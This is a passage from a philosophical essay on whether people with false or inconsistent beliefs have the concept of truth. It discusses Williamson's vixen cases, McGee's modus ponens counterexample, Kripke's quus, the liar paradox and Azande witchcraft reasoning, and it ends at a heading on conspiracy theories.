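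What the student means by "true" depends less on her community than what Burge's patient means by "arthritis". In an imagined community where "true" means "in the speaker's opinion", what she said in the seminar would be correct, but her remark about the train would mean that she had been sure it left at 11.40 and that this hadn't been her opinion. Before he saw the doctor, the patient's use of "arthritis" fitted his actual community and Burge's imagined one equally well, whereas the student's use of "true" already fits our community much better than the imagined one.

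It is also unclear whom she could defer to. Doctors can tell a patient what arthritis is, but the experts on truth are philosophers, who disagree about it. Moreover, anyone who accepts correction on any subject must treat her earlier opinion as possibly wrong. The patient did this when he gave up his view that he had arthritis in his thigh. That is evidence that he has the concept of truth, probably better evidence than any definition he might offer.

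### Two men who won't say that every vixen is a vixen

A dictionary would have corrected Burge's patient, but it could not help Peter and Stephen, two native English speakers Timothy Williamson imagines in *The Philosophy of Philosophy*. Both know that a vixen is a female fox, yet neither will assent to "Every vixen is a vixen".

Peter thinks that a sentence of the form "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes have never existed. He concludes that there are no vixens and that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

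Stephen believes that foxes exist, but he has a theory about vague words. Foxes evolved gradually, so some of their female ancestors were borderline cases, and he thinks it is neither true nor false that such an animal was a vixen. On his theory, "if she was a vixen, then she was a vixen", said of that animal, is also neither true nor false. A sentence beginning with "every" is true only if all its instances are, so Stephen won't say that every vixen is a vixen.

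Both men have strange views, and Peter's view about foxes is absurd. But they can follow an instruction to shut every window, and they can explain what a vixen is to a child. Their friends would argue with them about logic or foxes, but wouldn't offer to teach them English. Williamson concludes that they understand the sentence and can think the thought it expresses, so a person can do both without assenting to it.

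He argues against what *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls a strict link, on which anyone who understands a sentence of this kind must assent to it. His examples are compatible with a looser link. Perhaps people who understand such a sentence nearly always assent to it, or perhaps nobody could reject all such sentences at once.

### McGee's counterexample to modus ponens

McGee is a real example of someone like Peter and Stephen. In *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (1985), he argued that modus ponens has exceptions. This rule takes us from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q", and if any rule belongs to the concept that "if" expresses, this one does.

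His best-known example comes from the American presidential election of 1980. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

1. If a Republican wins, then if it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson.
2. A Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe that, because Carter was far more likely than Anderson to win if Reagan didn't.

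Suppose Reagan had an 80 per cent chance of winning, Carter 19 per cent and Anderson 1 per cent. The first premise is certain, since Reagan and Anderson were the only Republicans running, and the second has a probability of 81 per cent. But Reagan loses in 20 per cent of all cases and Anderson wins in 1 per cent, so the chance that Anderson wins if Reagan doesn't is only 1 in 20.

McGee still thought that modus ponens works for simple conditionals. In each of his counterexamples, one conditional contains another. He believed logicians had looked mostly at simple cases and generalised too quickly.

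McGee also proved that modus ponens conflicts with another principle that seems just as obvious, which lets us infer "if p, then if q, then r" from "if p and q, then r". Given some ordinary assumptions, the only conditional that satisfies both principles without exception is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. On that reading, "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is true simply because Reagan wins. He thought it was clear that people don't use "if" this way.

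*From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* calls McGee's example "highly controversial". Rubin and Lo Guercio (2024) argue in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens* that it misleads us partly because "a Republican" can mean either some particular Republican or any Republican at all. Whoever is right, someone can have the concept "if" without accepting every valid instance of modus ponens, or without every instance being valid. If McGee is right, some instances are invalid, so having the concept can't require accepting them all. If he is wrong, an accomplished logician has rejected some valid instances, and it would be absurd to say that he doesn't know what "if" means.

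### A philosopher who rejects part of the equivalence schema

A philosopher might treat the equivalence schema much as Stephen treats "Every vixen is a vixen". Suppose Tom is a borderline case of baldness, and she thinks the proposition that Tom is bald is neither true nor false. She infers that it isn't true. One instance of the schema is "the proposition that Tom is bald is true if and only if Tom is bald". She thinks the left side is false and the right side is neither true nor false, so she won't accept the instance.

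She may be mistaken about vagueness and truth, but she needs the concept of truth to make that mistake. She still accepts the instances about eels and trains, and she would agree with Horwich about nearly everything people do with the word "true".

McGee's paper describes a more surprising way to reach the same position. Suppose that linguists prove that modus ponens always preserves truth. A woman sees what looks like a large fish in a distant net. She believes that it is a fish, and that if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. If she calls both beliefs true, the linguists' proof commits her to calling it true that if the creature has lungs, it is a lungfish. But she doesn't believe this, because lungfish are rare and an animal with lungs is more likely to be a porpoise.

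She must therefore either refuse to call one of her own beliefs true or call something true that she doesn't believe. McGee takes this as evidence that modus ponens doesn't always preserve truth. Someone who wants to keep modus ponens could instead deny that believing something always goes with believing that it is true. Either way, a thoughtful person rejects something that looked true by definition, and neither choice is a sign that she doesn't understand the words.

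### Which inferences are required?

Williamson holds that having the concept that "and" expresses doesn't require any particular inference. Inferentialists reasonably ask what, then, makes it true that someone means *and* by the word. Peacocke and Boghossian answer that the person must be ready to make certain inferences, such as from "p and q" to "p".

The dispute became sharpest over another of Williamson's invented characters, Simon, who rejects the step from "p and q" to "p". Boghossian argues in *Williamson on the A Priori and the Analytic* that Simon is not an intelligible counterexample. His view is easy to sympathise with, because we don't know what a man has told us if he says "It's raining and it's cold" but adds that he has no idea whether it's raining.

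Williamson's *Reply to Boghossian on the A Priori and the Analytic* describes the thinker more carefully, as someone who is competent with "and" but refuses to treat the step from "p and q" to p as logically valid. Such a thinker is much easier to understand. He might hold, for instance, that "p and q" has no truth value whenever either half has none, and that it is reasonable to accept anything that isn't false. If p is false and q is a borderline case, he may accept "p and q", because on his view it isn't false, but he will refuse to infer p. He will still infer that it's raining from "It's raining and it's cold", and take an umbrella.

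An inferentialist can reply that such people are still inclined to make the inference, but their theories override the inclination. Horwich makes a similar reply about the equivalence schema. Williamson answers that inclinations can disappear. In *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), he gives the example of a beginner in mathematics who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake.

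The example shows that inclinations can fade. But an inferentialist will say that the temptation to make a mistake was never part of having a mathematical concept, so someone who loses it understands the concept as well as before. Stephen's case supports Williamson better. If Stephen no longer feels inclined to accept "Every vixen is a vixen" after living with his theory for twenty years, it would be strange to say that he stopped being able to think about vixens when the inclination disappeared.

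Boghossian's *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* distinguishes a "Constitutive" type of justification from a "Basis" type. Roughly, on the Constitutive type, being ready to make an inference is part of understanding. On the Basis type, understanding a claim puts someone in a position to see that it is true, but she may understand it and still fail to see this. Williamson denies that either type has any cases. Even if Boghossian is right about the Basis type, it gives him no reason to say that Stephen lacks a concept.

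Peter, Stephen and McGee each reject very little. Their cases suggest that a person could reject any one of the ordinary inferences and keep the concept of truth, but it doesn't follow that she could reject them all. Davidson made the same point about false beliefs. Suppose that a woman never infers "it's true that it's raining" from "it's raining", or the reverse, makes no such inferences on any other subject, and doesn't care how anyone else uses "true". Then nothing connects her word with truth. So the inferentialists seem right that a thinker must make enough of the ordinary inferences, and Williamson seems right that she needn't accept any particular one.

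### Plus and quus

Peter and Stephen can explain why they refuse to assent. If we have only a list of someone's answers, it is harder to tell whether they are making mistakes or using a different concept. Saul Kripke raised this problem in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, using an arithmetic example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains in detail.

Kripke defines a function called quaddition, or "quus":

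- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quus, a function that agrees with plus on every pair of numbers you have added before. All your earlier answers therefore fit his suggestion. He admits that it is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, he says, some fact about you must make it false, and he asks you to name that fact.

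We can also ask the question about someone who really does give the deviant answers. Suppose that a pupil answers four questions as follows.

| Question | Her answer | If she means plus | If she means quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 | 22 | right | right |
| 30 + 25 | 55 | right | right |
| 68 + 57 | 5 | wrong | right |
| 90 + 3 | 5 | wrong | right |

Either she means plus and makes mistakes with large numbers, or she means quus and has made no mistakes. More answers of the same kind won't settle which, because for any finite list of answers, some function gives exactly those answers. If she means that function, she has been right every time, but she could also mean plus and be wrong wherever her answer isn't the sum. Both hypotheses predict the whole list, so their likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' theorem the list doesn't change the odds between them.

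Correct answers don't establish what she means either. If she had said 125, she might still mean a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to add in a lifetime.

If what a person means is fixed by how she is disposed to answer, including answers she never gives, she can never make a systematic mistake. Kripke's sceptic considers someone who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6, and 12 to 6 + 7. Any teacher would say she is adding badly. Perhaps she counts the six itself as the first step, so for 6 + 5 she counts six, seven, eight, nine, ten. But if her dispositions fix what she means, she isn't adding at all, and her answers are the correct values of some other function.

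If we infer from a person's many false beliefs that she means something else by "true", we risk making it impossible for her to be persistently wrong about what is true. When we read her meaning off the list of things she calls true, every lasting error counts as a correct use of a different concept.

### A speaker who trusts the almanac

Someone who reserves "true" for what an authority says, as B did with the mayor, can be described in the same two ways. Suppose that Ines has called 200 statements true, all of them from the village almanac, and that 10 of them are false. Either she means *true* and has made 10 mistakes because she trusts the almanac too much, or she means *in the almanac* and has made none. An interpreter who only wanted to minimise her errors would choose the second interpretation, no matter how ordinary her trust in the almanac was.

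A better approach is to find a case in which the two concepts come apart and see what she does. The almanac gives high tide as 6.10, and at 7.10 Ines is standing on the harbour wall watching the water rise. She might say any of the following:

- "Then it isn't true. The printer must have made a mistake."
- "It's true that high tide was at 6.10, but high tide wasn't at 6.10."
- "High tide was at 6.10. That's true, and your watch is wrong."

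The printer remark suggests that she means *true* and had relied on the almanac as evidence. If she says "It's true that high tide was at 6.10, but high tide wasn't at 6.10" and stands by this, she probably means *in the almanac* by "true". When she blames the watch, she is being stubborn, and she may go on to blame the harbour master and her own eyes. But she still won't accept "it's true that high tide was at 6.10" without accepting "high tide was at 6.10", or the reverse, and she rejects the evidence so that she can keep both. Her refusal to accept correction about the tide is therefore some evidence that she has the concept of truth, although it also suggests that she is bad at finding out what is true.

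Another test is how Ines uses "true" for subjects the almanac doesn't cover. If she had toast for breakfast and agrees that it's true that she did, she can't mean "in the almanac" by "true". As with B, it also matters whether she would accept correction from other speakers about the word. If she doesn't care how they use it, what she means by it depends more on her own use.

### Kripke's doubt about such tests

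Kripke's sceptic would point out that every test adds only a few more answers to a finite list. Whatever Ines replies, we can invent a rival meaning of "true" that fits her answers. For example, she might mean *true if somebody asks about it before 2040, and otherwise in the almanac*, and all her replies so far would be the same.

It doesn't help to ask how Ines decides what to call true. Someone who means plus could say that she combines a heap of 68 marbles with a heap of 57 and counts them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may mean *quount*, which agrees with counting only for small heaps. He could say the same about Ines's words for checking and for evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) also reports Boghossian's point that if the argument works for words, it works just as well for thoughts. So we can't avoid the argument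 by saying that Ines has the right concept in mind whatever she means by the word.

This is a weak reason to doubt ordinary evidence. The rival hypothesis, which includes a date, is more complicated than *true* and explains nothing extra, and we routinely reject such hypotheses. But this doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who grants us perfect knowledge of everything the speaker has done and thought, and asks what makes one hypothesis correct. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis, but he doubts that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be right or wrong about.

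If he is right, his doubt applies to everyone, and no fact makes either Ines or a well-informed person mean *true* by "true". The argument doesn't depend on a person's false beliefs, so it can't show that people with many of them lack the concept while others have it.

Kripke's Wittgenstein still allows us to say what people mean. A community may say that someone means plus by "plus" if her answers agree with everyone else's in enough cases. Applied to "true", this approach should not require agreement about which statements are true, because a lone astronomer in a village of astrologers would then lack the concept. More plausibly, a speaker must, like others, call true what she believes and take the word back when she changes her mind. Ines can do both even if she is wrong about every tide in the almanac.

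## The liar paradox and the inconsistent use of "true"

Ines is wrong about the tides because she trusts a bad almanac, and she could correct her mistake with a better one. But even well-informed people seem ready to accept every instance of the equivalence schema, and some instances lead to a contradiction. If accepting inconsistent principles meant that someone lacked the concept of truth, hardly anyone would have it.

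### Deriving the contradiction

The contradiction comes from the sentence F, defined as "F is false." Since F is a sentence, the easiest form of the schema to use is "the sentence 'p' is true if and only if p".

1. F is the sentence "F is false", because that is what we named F.
2. "F is false" is true if and only if F is false. This is an instance of the schema.
3. So F is true if and only if F is false, by 1 and 2.
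4. F is either true or false.
5. If F is true, then by 3 it is also false.
6. If F is false, then by 3 it is also true.
7. So F is both true and false.

A false sentence is not true, so F is both true and not true. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. For example, since F is true, either F is true or the sea is on top of the mountain. But F is also not true, so the sea is on top of the mountain.

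The obvious reply, rejecting line 4 and saying that F is neither true nor false, does not seem to work for the sentence U, "U is not true." By the same reasoning, U is true if and only if U is not true. To derive a contradiction, we need only assume that U is either true or not true, and a sentence that is neither true nor false is presumably not true.

People can produce such sentences by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives the example of someone who writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard without realising that he is in room 101. In another example, Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Neither is talking about their own remark, and either remark would be harmless if the other person had said something about the weather. So a speaker can't always tell by examining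 a sentence that it is paradoxical.

### Tarski's two languages

Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, traced the contradiction to two assumptions. One is that the language is "semantically closed", meaning that it has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, and that its speakers can assert every instance of the schema. The other is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. Any language that satisfies both assumptions is inconsistent. Tarski wasn't willing to change logic, so he rejected semantically closed languages.

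Tarski avoided the liar paradox by using two languages. The object language might contain sentences about snow and trains, but it has no word for the truth of its own sentences. The metalanguage contains everything in the object language, plus a word "true" that applies to the object language's sentences. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true," therefore can't be formed in the object language. Anyone who wants to discuss the truth of sentences in the metalanguage needs a third language, and so on.

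Tarski was more cautious about English and Polish. Everyday languages have no exact rules about which sentences their speakers may assert, so he thought the question of whether they are consistent had no exact meaning. He only guessed that an exact language as much like ours as possible would be inconsistent.

Tarski's hierarchy is also a poor description of the everyday word "true". Kripke pointed out that two people can each say that everything the other says is true. Neither has said anything paradoxical, but the hierarchy would require each person's "true" to be at a higher level than the other's, which is impossible.

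Tarski's result does not imply that ordinary speakers lack the concept of truth. He wanted his definition to capture "the actual meaning of an old notion", so he assumed that people already had that notion.

### Accepting principles that cannot all be true

Several philosophers think the contradiction comes from the ordinary meaning of "true". Charles Chihara suggested that people accept the schema by convention, even though it is inconsistent, and that this is why every step of the derivation seems compelling.

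Matti Eklund connects this idea with what it takes to understand a word. In *Reply to Beall and Priest* (2008), he calls a principle "meaning-constitutive" if being disposed to accept it is part of competence with the words in it. He holds that some of these principles are not true. On his view, a person who wasn't inclined to accept line 2 of the derivation would show that she didn't fully understand "true". Being drawn to inconsistent principles is therefore evidence that a speaker is competent.

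Eklund still thinks that "true" stands for something, namely whatever comes closest to making all its principles correct. The word "electron" seems to work similarly, since physicists have changed many of their beliefs about electrons but still use the word for the same particles. Båve, in *On Using Inconsistent Expressions*, objects that this account fails for principles that belong to a word's meaning. Suppose a mathematician uses "tau" for the smallest odd number that is divisible by four. There is no such number, and nobody would say that tau is whichever number comes closest. Båve argues that if every instance of the schema belongs to the meaning of "true", we should treat "true" like "tau".

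This is a strong objection to Eklund's view of what "true" stands for, but it concerns the property of being true, not the concept. The mathematician can wonder how large tau is and try to calculate it, so she has a concept of tau even though there is no such number. Chemists likewise had a concept of phlogiston even though there is no such substance.

Kevin Scharp locates the fault in the concept of truth itself. A draft of his book *Replacing Truth* (Scharp 2010) describes a community that has two ways of telling whether one thing is "up above" another. When people can see both things, they judge by looking. Otherwise they work out whether the line between the two is parallel to a fixed direction that they call Standard Up. The two methods agree on a flat surface but sometimes conflict on a sphere. People who live on a sphere might use the phrase for centuries without noticing the conflict,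 and thinking hard about what they mean wouldn't reveal it, because they would have to find out the shape of their planet.

These people plainly have a concept of one thing being above another, and it serves them well most of the time. Scharp thinks the concept of truth is like this, as was the concept of mass before Einstein. Physicists held that an object's mass is its momentum divided by its velocity, and that its mass is the same in every frame of reference. Relativity implies that these principles can't both be true, but it would be absurd to say Newton could not think about mass.

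Scharp disagrees with Eklund about what having such a concept requires. He invents the word "rable", which applies to every table and does not apply to anything red. In his example, Otto learns the word, realises that red tables make it inconsistent, and trains himself out of any inclination to accept both rules. On Eklund's view, Otto would then no longer have the concept, although he understands it better than before. Scharp proposes instead that anyone who has a concept is entitled to believe its basic principles until she finds a reason to doubt them. His proposal also fits the philosopher who rejects the instance of the schema about Tom's baldness, because she has the concept and thinks she has found such a reason.

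For theoretical work on language, Scharp would replace truth with two concepts, ascending truth and descending truth. Ascending truth keeps the inference from p to "p is true", and descending truth keeps the reverse inference. He doesn't want people to stop saying "true". Scharp (2018) repeats in *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth* that the ordinary concept is legitimate in most situations.

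If Scharp is right, someone can have the concept of truth, apply it as well as anyone could, and still reach contradictions because the concept is faulty. A person with many false beliefs about museums would have the same faulty concept of truth as her better-informed neighbours.

### The view that "true" expresses no concept

In *The Concept of Truth and the Semantics of the Truth Predicate*, Badici and Ludwig (2007) argue for the stronger view that the English word "true" expresses no concept at all. They still hold that English speakers grasp the concept of truth and think with it, but can't express it in the language they are thinking about.

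Their argument starts with people who can already think about whether the sentences of their language are true, and who want a word for this. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If the new word "true" expresses the concept of truth, then whatever the concept guarantees must still hold when people say it with the new word.
2. The concept guarantees every instance of the schema for sentences that are fully meaningful.
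3. If "true" expresses the concept, U is such a sentence, so "U is true if and only if U is not true" must be true.
4. That instance is a contradiction, so it isn't true.
5. So the new word doesn't express the concept of truth.

Since people meant "true" to express only this concept, Badici and Ludwig conclude that it expresses none. On their view, sentences that contain the word are neither true nor false, including "What you said about the train is true".

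The claim that "true" expresses no concept is less startling than it sounds, because it uses "concept" in a strict sense. A concept must draw a sharp line between what it applies to and what it doesn't, so vague words such as "bald" don't express concepts either. People still use "bald" and "true" according to familiar rules and understand each other well enough. When someone says that your remark about the train is true, you know which thought she is trying to express, so it hardly matters that her words don't strictly express it. In a 1967 passage that *A truth predicate in the object language* quotes, Donald Davidson raised the similar possibility that we grasp the concept of truth in understanding another person's language but cannot communicate it to him.

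The view seems to threaten Davidson's method of interpretation, which relies on a theory of when sentences are true. If the speaker's language contains a word like "true", the interpreter's theory must include statements that use an equally defective word, and those statements won't be true. Badici and Ludwig reply that the interpreter doesn't have to assert these statements, but needs to know what the axioms of the truth theory mean and which proofs to trust. When the theory proves that a sentence is true if and only if p, she can infer that the sentence means that p. For example, she can say that the French sentence "U n'est pas vraie" means that U is not true, because people use the French and English words by the same rules. Her report is true although neither the French sentence nor its translation is.

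They also argue against views like Horwich's, on which understanding truth consists only in accepting the schema. Imagine a language with two words for truth, "true" and "sooth", each with its own schema. Let S be the sentence "S is not true." S is paradoxical, but "S is not sooth" seems a sensible thing to say about it. They conclude that the two words differ in meaning, although people introduced both to express the same concept and gave them matching schemas. This argument is unconvincing. By the schema for "sooth", S is sooth if and only if S is not true. Anyone who says that S is not sooth must therefore conclude that S is true, and the schema for "true" then produces the usual contradiction, only one step later.

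A more general worry is that the paradox might return in thought. Someone can think "What I am thinking now is not true" without saying anything, and if the concept of truth applies to thoughts, a fault in the English word doesn't explain why this thought is paradoxical. Badici and Ludwig recognise the problem, but they refer only to unpublished work by Badici for a solution. Unless that work succeeds, they haven't shown that the fault lies in the word rather than in the concept, as Scharp thinks.

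### Whether ordinary speakers accept the whole schema

Perhaps ordinary speakers were never committed to every instance of the schema. Kripke's theory of truth, published in 1975, describes a way of using "true" that avoids this commitment. It sorts sentences in stages:

1. At the start, "true" applies to nothing.
2. Sentences that don't contain "true" go into a true pile or a false pile. "Snow is white" goes into the true pile, and "Snow is green" into the false one.
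3. Sentences about those sentences come next. "'Snow is white' is true" goes into the true pile.
4. The sorting continues until no further sentence can join either pile.

We never put F or U in a pile, because we would already have to know where each one belonged before we could place it. They fall into a gap between true and false, where the facts about snow and trains don't settle whether a sentence is true. When the sorting is finished, a sentence always has the same status as the claim that it is true. People can therefore move from "snow is white" to "it is true that snow is white" and back, as they always have. But the instance of the schema for U is in the gap, so they needn't accept it.

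Putting U in the gap creates a problem because U is then surely not true, which is exactly what U means. In Kripke's language the sentence "U is not true" is also in the gap, so his followers can't make a true statement of their own solution in it. Some add a new expression and say that U is not determinately true. A critic can then construct the sentence "This sentence is not determinately true", and the same problem arises again.

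Another option is to count everything in the gap as not true. Then U is not true, and we can say so, but we must add that what we just said is not true either. B, who relied on the mayor, did something similar when she denied that some of her own beliefs were true, which gave us reason to doubt that she meant *true* by the word. A logician gives us no such reason if, after years of trying to avoid it, she does this for U and a few similar sentences.

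It is also hard to say which instances a careful speaker should reject. Horwich proposed rejecting as few as possible while avoiding paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGee proved that there are uncountably many ways to keep as many instances as consistency allows, and that no mechanical procedure could list the instances kept in any of them. Ordinary speakers are therefore unlikely to have been following such a rule. Båve argues that it is simpler to suppose they are disposed to accept every instance.

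He is probably right about the disposition. Most people who meet the paradox for the first time accept each step. But when they reach the contradiction, they usually assume that something has gone wrong and go back to look for it. So they were inclined to accept each instance without being determined to keep them all whatever followed.

### Priest's true contradictions

Graham Priest thinks that nothing has gone wrong, and that U is both true and not true. The view that some contradictions are true is called dialetheism. Priest keeps the schema and the principle that every sentence is either true or not true. He rejects the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, so he doesn't have to say that the sea is on top of the mountain. That conclusion depended on starting from "either F is true or the sea is on top of the mountain" and using "F is not true" to rule out the first half. If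 F is true as well as not true, the first half is still correct, so we can't conclude anything about the sea.

Critics doubt that Priest can say that an ordinary sentence is only true. Even if he says that "the last train left at 11.10" is true and not false, his logic still allows it to be false. Scharp objects instead to the dialetheists' assumption that principles that belong to a word's meaning must be true. He thinks it is more reasonable to give up this assumption than to accept a contradiction.

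Even if Priest is wrong, he is a poor example of someone who lacks the concept of truth. He accepts the instance of the schema for U, which other logicians work hard to avoid, and he accepts the contradiction because he thinks the argument for it is sound.

### If inconsistency meant having no concept

If anyone disposed to accept inconsistent principles about truth lacked the concept, then judges, historians and four-year-olds who say "that's not true" would all lack it. The only people who might have it would be a few logicians who had trained themselves to reject the instances that lead to contradiction. But these logicians discovered that they needed to reject them by reasoning about which sentences could be true, so they would have done that reasoning without the concept of truth.

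Anyone who drew this conclusion about himself would also undermine his own argument, because its first premise is that certain principles can't all be true, and he couldn't think that without the concept of truth. If Davidson and Asay are right that every believer has the concept, he would have to accept that nobody believes anything, including the inconsistent principles.

None of these philosophers accepts that people lack the concept of truth. Douglas Patterson perhaps comes closest. He holds that understanding English means having a certain mental relation to an inconsistent theory of what its sentences mean. He concludes that English sentences are meaningless, and that people communicate because they all treat the sentences as meaningful in the same way. Scharp replies that no argument for this conclusion could have premises more certain than the claim that English is meaningful. He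 asks us to imagine a newspaper reporting that scientists have found French to be meaningless. Patterson's view also makes false belief harder to describe. If "The museum is open on Mondays" means nothing, a woman who says it hasn't said anything false, though she may still have a false belief about the museum.

Båve accepts a less serious drawback. He argues that if the whole schema belongs to the meaning of "true", then a theorist who knows this and uses the word in its ordinary sense is committed to a contradiction. She can't avoid this by rejecting the bad instances, just as someone who says she is using classical logic can't refuse one of its theorems. He therefore recommends that she stop using "true". Instead of "Everything Oscar says is true", she could say "For every p, if Oscar says that p, then p", provided that logicians can define this way of speaking consistently. She would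 lose a useful word and would have to explain what makes an argument valid without saying that it preserves truth, but she could still say that Oscar was wrong about the eels.

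## People who accept contradictions

People also seem to accept contradictions that have nothing to do with the word "true". Philosophers have argued most about the witchcraft beliefs of the Azande, a central African people whom the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in a 1937 book. More recently, psychologists reported that the more strongly people believe a famous person was murdered, the more strongly they believe that person is still alive. If people don't mind contradicting themselves, perhaps calling something true rules nothing out for them, and it is fair to ask whether they have the concept of truth.

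### The inheritance of witchcraft

The Azande told Evans-Pritchard that a witch's body contains a witchcraft substance, which passes from father to son and from mother to daughter. They could look for it by examining a body after death. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, sets out the argument that seems to follow. With one gap filled in, it runs:

1. A man is a witch if and only if he has witchcraft substance.
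2. A man has the substance if and only if his father had it.
3. All the men of a clan descend from one founder through the male line.
4. A certain man in the clan is a witch.
5. So his father had the substance, and so did every earlier father back to the founder.
6. So every man who descends from the founder has it too, and all the men of the clan are witches.

The Azande seemed to accept the four premises but not the conclusion that all the men of the clan were witches. In practice they suspected only a known witch's close paternal relatives. Evans-Pritchard reported that they saw the sense of the argument but still rejected its conclusion.

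They had several ways of doing so. Some said the substance can be "cool", so a man may have it without being an active witch. Others said only very close relatives inherit it. A family could also say the witch was illegitimate and so didn't belong to the clan.

Merrilee Salmon and Timm Triplett think this is ordinary reasoning, in which the Azande knew the conclusion was false and inferred that a premise must be false too. Richard Jennings objects that Evans-Pritchard recorded the replies of individuals, not a change in what the Azande as a society believed. He may be right about the society, but our question is about individual believers. A man has no reason to explain why his cousin isn't a witch unless he sees that "all the men of my clan are witches" and "my cousin isn't a witch" can't both be true.

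David Cooper suggested instead that the Azande reasoned about witchcraft with a three-valued logic, in which a sentence can be true, false or indeterminate. If the claim about inheritance is indeterminate, the contradiction disappears. Salmon replied that this also makes "not all Azande are witches" indeterminate, but the Azande thought it was plainly true, because they had examined bodies and found no witchcraft substance in some of them.

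Azande beliefs about vengeance contained a similar conflict. When a man died, his family blamed a witch and used magic to kill the witch in return. But when the supposed witch died, his own family also blamed witchcraft and took revenge on somebody else. The first family therefore thought that magic had killed him for his crimes, while his own family thought that he was a victim. Families kept the names secret, so they seldom discovered the conflict, but the princes knew about it because they had to approve each act of vengeance. When Evans-Pritchard asked Prince Gangura about it, he smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system, which suggests that he saw the contradiction as a problem.

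This evidence is old and comes from one observer's questions. Braak spent three months in the Zande town of Yambio and never saw a witchdoctor, although they worked openly in Evans-Pritchard's time.

### Lévy-Bruhl and Quine

The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl argued in 1910 that people in what he called primitive societies have a "prelogical" way of thinking. He meant that they take no particular care to avoid contradictions, not that they seek them out. A favourite example was the Bororo of Brazil, who reportedly insisted that they were red macaws. He abandoned the word "prelogical" in notebooks he kept at the end of his life.

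Evans-Pritchard knew the theory well and rejected it. Mounce (1973) explains in *Understanding a Primitive Society* that Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande reasoned as validly as Europeans but from different premises. Someone who believes that witches cause misfortune is being logical when he blames a witch for his own. Most Zande conversation was about ordinary matters, and Evans-Pritchard had no difficulty using their ideas about witchcraft once he had learned them.

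The philosopher W. V. Quine made a more general objection in his essay "Carnap and Logical Truth". Suppose a traveller reports that a people accept sentences of the form "q ka bu q", which his dictionary translates as "p and not p". His only evidence that "ka" means *and* would be that people accept a sentence joined by "ka" when they accept both halves. His only evidence that "bu" means *not* would be that they reject "bu q" when they accept q. If they accept "q ka bu q", at least one of these patterns fails, so the report is better evidence that his dictionary is wrong than that they believe contradictions. Quine concluded that people appeared "prelogical" because they had been badly translated. Davidson later made this idea part of his principle of charity.

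The anthropologist Jon Christopher Crocker later found that, among the Bororo, only the men say that they are red macaws. Bororo women keep red macaws as pets, and the men depend on the women in important ways, so Crocker took the remark as an ironic comment on the men's position. He also found that the Bororo believed that both men and macaws were in touch with spirits, and that belief doesn't seem to be a metaphor. The better translation removed the contradiction but left a belief that a European would call false.

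Quine's objection applies less well to the Azande, because no single sentence they accepted has the form "p and not p". They accepted four premises and denied what follows from them. We could translate the claim about inheritance as "witchcraft runs in families", which, like "red hair runs in families", allows exceptions. That would fit what the Azande did, but Evans-Pritchard says they in theory extended the charge to all of a witch's clansmen. Quine thought a translator should be most reluctant to translate people as denying what is obvious, and a conclusion that takes several steps to reach is less obvious than "it isn't both raining and not raining".

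### Winch and his critics

The British philosopher Peter Winch thought that even Evans-Pritchard had misunderstood the Azande by judging their beliefs against science. In a 1964 essay, summarised in Lukes's *Synopsis of Winch*, he argued that Zande ideas about witchcraft are part of a way of dealing with misfortune, resentment and revenge, not a theory of how the world works. The Azande use them to ask who has harmed a particular man, and have no reason to work out what they imply for a whole clan. Winch concluded that a European who presses Zande thought "where it would not naturally go – to a contradiction" is the one who misunderstands.

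Winch accepted that we can't make sense of people whose thought meets no demand for consistency, and that people must be able to check their beliefs against something independent. But he held that we have to study how a people live to learn what counts as consistency for them.

Mounce agreed that science needn't supply the only standard of what is real, but he doubted Winch's description of what the Azande were doing. His evidence is the poison oracle. A man who suspects that Ndoruma has put bad medicine on his roof gives poison to a chicken and asks whether Ndoruma did it. If the chicken dies, the answer is yes. He then checks this answer by giving poison to another chicken, which must survive to confirm it. If both die, the verdicts conflict and he has to start again.

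Mounce compares this to checking whether a witness is reliable, which makes sense only if there is something for the witness to be right or wrong about. When events contradicted the oracle, the Azande also explained the failure by saying that the poison was bad, the man who gave it was unclean, or sorcery had interfered. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) uses the anthropologist Robin Horton's phrase "secondary elaborations" for such explanations. They protect the oracle from refutation, which is a serious fault in a method of inquiry, but people who didn't care whether the oracle had been right wouldn't need them.

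Mounce seems to be right about the oracle, and his point doesn't depend on whether the Zande question contained a word meaning exactly "truly". Two conflicting answers count as a failure under the procedure. Winch may still be right that the Azande had never needed to decide about the whole clan. On both views, they could think of an accusation as true or false.

French offers another reason why the Azande tolerated conflict in one place and not in another. He suggests that they regarded their general ideas about witchcraft as incomplete, and as roughly right but not true in every detail. They often told Evans-Pritchard that they didn't know how witchcraft worked and that an older man might. Many people would say much the same about electricity. If French is right, the Azande distinguished between accepting an idea and thinking it strictly true, and that would be an odd sign that they lacked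 the concept of truth.

### Conspiracy theories that contradict each other

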